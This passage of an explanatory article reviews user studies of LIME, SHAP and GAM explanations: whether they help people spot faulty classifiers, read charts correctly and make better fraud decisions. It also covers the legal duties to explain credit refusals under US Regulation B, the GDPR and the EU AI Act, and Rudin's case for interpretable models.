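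In two further experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning examined the classifier that had learned to rely on words like "Posting". The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. It was less accurate than the original on the newsgroup test posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

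In one experiment, crowd workers saw explanations for up to six posts, each listing up to six words, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment compared LIME with a simpler method that removes words one after another. It also compared choosing posts at random with choosing them to cover as many important words as possible. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. Participants did well with all four, and best with LIME and the wider coverage. Since the simpler method also worked, much of the benefit probably came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

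In the other experiment, workers marked words in LIME's explanations that they thought the original classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words and passed the result to new workers. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total and made the classifier better at judging the web pages. With the wider coverage, workers removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those. The task suited them because it is easy to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. It is harder to judge whether the score given to a column in a medical or financial table is reasonable.

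### Matching people's intuitions

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP's scores match the way people share out credit. In the first scenario, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point. In the second scenario, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together won $5, a prize based only on the best result. Fifty-two people divided the money among the men. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks.

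The participants already knew how the sickness score and the prize worked, so the study measured their sense of a fair division, not whether SHAP helps people understand an unfamiliar model. In the first scenario, a user could agree with the division and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Fever is assigned +1, but curing it would raise the patient's sickness score from 2 to 5, because a cough alone scores 5.

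### Do data scientists read the charts correctly?

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income and a tool for interpreting it. Five used SHAP to explain boosted decision trees. The other six used a GAM, a model that people can read directly from one chart per feature. The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

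On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed the odd age. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user who saw the jump at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same two models. For charts that explained a single prediction, only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the scores represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Some participants saw altered charts in which the least important features appeared most important. This made them less confident in the model, but no less inclined to call it ready for deployment.

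Participants read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort. The difference could come from the design of the charts as well as from the methods. Choosing the GAM for its easier charts would not have reduced predictive accuracy, since it scored 0.907 on the test data and the boosted trees scored 0.904.

Experts use SHAP differently from novices, though not always better. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore data about the Titanic's passengers. The novices based their whole account of the data on SHAP's charts and treated the charts as the truth. The experts used SHAP to check ideas they already had, and often ignored it and wrote their own code. Several experts also blamed SHAP for problems caused by the data or the model. On ten questions about the results, novices averaged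 80.9% and experts 74.2%, apparently because the novices had studied the charts more closely. This gap may be due to chance, since there were only 23 participants and their scores varied widely.

### Do people make better decisions?

Fraud detection is a useful test of explanations because the right answers eventually emerge and mistakes cost money. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts real online purchases, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time when they saw only the details of the purchase, and 51.0% when they also saw the model's score. When an explanation was added to the score, accuracy was 58.6% with LIME and 59.7% with SHAP, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

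Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's own data, and the analysts could refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. The researchers estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose, instead of counting correct answers. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

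| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and model score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster. Neither LIME nor SHAP significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and SHAP significantly slowed the analysts down. However, SHAP was the first explanation they saw, and they may have learned to ignore later ones. They also felt more confident with explanations, reporting that they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone. Three analysts at one retailer are too few to show that explanations never help, but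 the fake explanations are a valuable check that most studies lack.

In an earlier study with more encouraging results, five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without the model. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the predictions alone may account for this benefit.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the study of eight SHAP versions with 37 participants, found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Three versions clearly raised confidence: the conditional version, one that used average values as its baseline, and one that compared each case with similar cases that the model would score differently. The version that participants found clearest, which draws every missing feature independently, did not reliably improve their accuracy either. Better results on standard tests, such as deletion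 curves, did not go with greater clarity or confidence. The paper warns that explanations could encourage people to defer to a model too readily, but the study shows only a risk of this harm, because accuracy did not reliably fall.

Even when an explanation improves decisions, its content may not be the reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deception in texts. Highlighting words with LIME helped them, but so did highlighting words at random. Perhaps any highlighting made them read more carefully. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often helped people no more than the AI's prediction alone. In its own experiments, explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more without making them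 more accurate on average.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* stating the principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B puts it into practice. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their chances. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists some of the regulation's sample reasons, including "length of employment" and "no credit file".

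The official interpretation of Regulation B says the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the lender cannot give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, stated that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025 along with other guidance, but the duty did not change. A 2026 rule removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, but kept the requirement to send notices.

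The regulator does not prescribe SHAP or any other single method. SHAP's popularity in the Bank of England survey shows that firms use it, not that a supervisor has approved it. The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The choice of comparison group affects the answer, as the choice of off values does in SHAP. Someone whose debts are typical of all applicants but higher than those of applicants who only just passed might see debt listed under the first method but not the second.

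The Wells Fargo method mentioned earlier, which chooses reasons by their Shapley values, comes from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later applied for a patent on it. The method has four steps:

1. Group related columns into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the reference.
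3. Use Shapley's formula to divide the difference between the two applicants' predicted risks among the factors.
4. List the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

One example compares an applicant with a strong reference profile, in which each variable is at a favourable 75th percentile. The age of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59% of the difference, and the number of recent credit inquiries is the only other important factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the pass mark, which the method also allows.

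*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that scores can add up exactly even if the lender chose an unsuitable reference. It also describes two difficulties with grouping columns. A high score for a group of columns about revolving credit, such as credit cards, does not show whether the applicant's balance is too high or their limit too low, so the lender still has to decide what to write. The scores of single columns also do not generally add up to the group's Shapley value, so a lender that already has TreeSHAP scores must calculate the group's value separately.

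Explanations can also be made to hide what a model relies on, so an auditor needs access to the model as well as its scores.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person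 may see.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A SHAP score does not directly provide this, as the earlier example of three lending models showed. But a company could find out by changing the customer's data and rerunning the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, when organisations base decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. That date may have changed, because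 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems in November 2025. Like the court's ruling, the article does not name LIME, SHAP or any other method.

### Explaining a complex model or replacing it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions should rest on models people can read directly. In Kaur and colleagues' summary of her argument, an explanation added afterwards may not faithfully represent the model's behaviour. She adds that an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. At least for data with meaningful columns, she also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. The results for GAMs in Kaur and colleagues' study and in Bordt and von Luxburg's tests support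 her view of accuracy.

Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that readable models do not suit every task. A scoring formula with five to ten features may work in medicine but is inadequate for text, and elsewhere readability can reduce accuracy, flexibility or efficiency. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for tabular data such as credit applications, where a GAM may predict as well as a more complex model. People can still read such a model carelessly, as did the data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38 on a GAM's chart. But because the chart showed the model itself, a more careful reader could have found the fault without wondering whether the explanation was wrong.

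LIME and SHAP are easier to defend as debugging aids, because a developer can test their explanations. If LIME highlights the snow, the developer can try the classifier on huskies in snow, and if it highlights "Posting", they can retrain the classifier without that word. A misleading score then leads to an unnecessary experiment. An applicant who receives a misleading reason for a refusal usually cannot query the bank's model, and might spend months paying off a debt that did not affect the decision.
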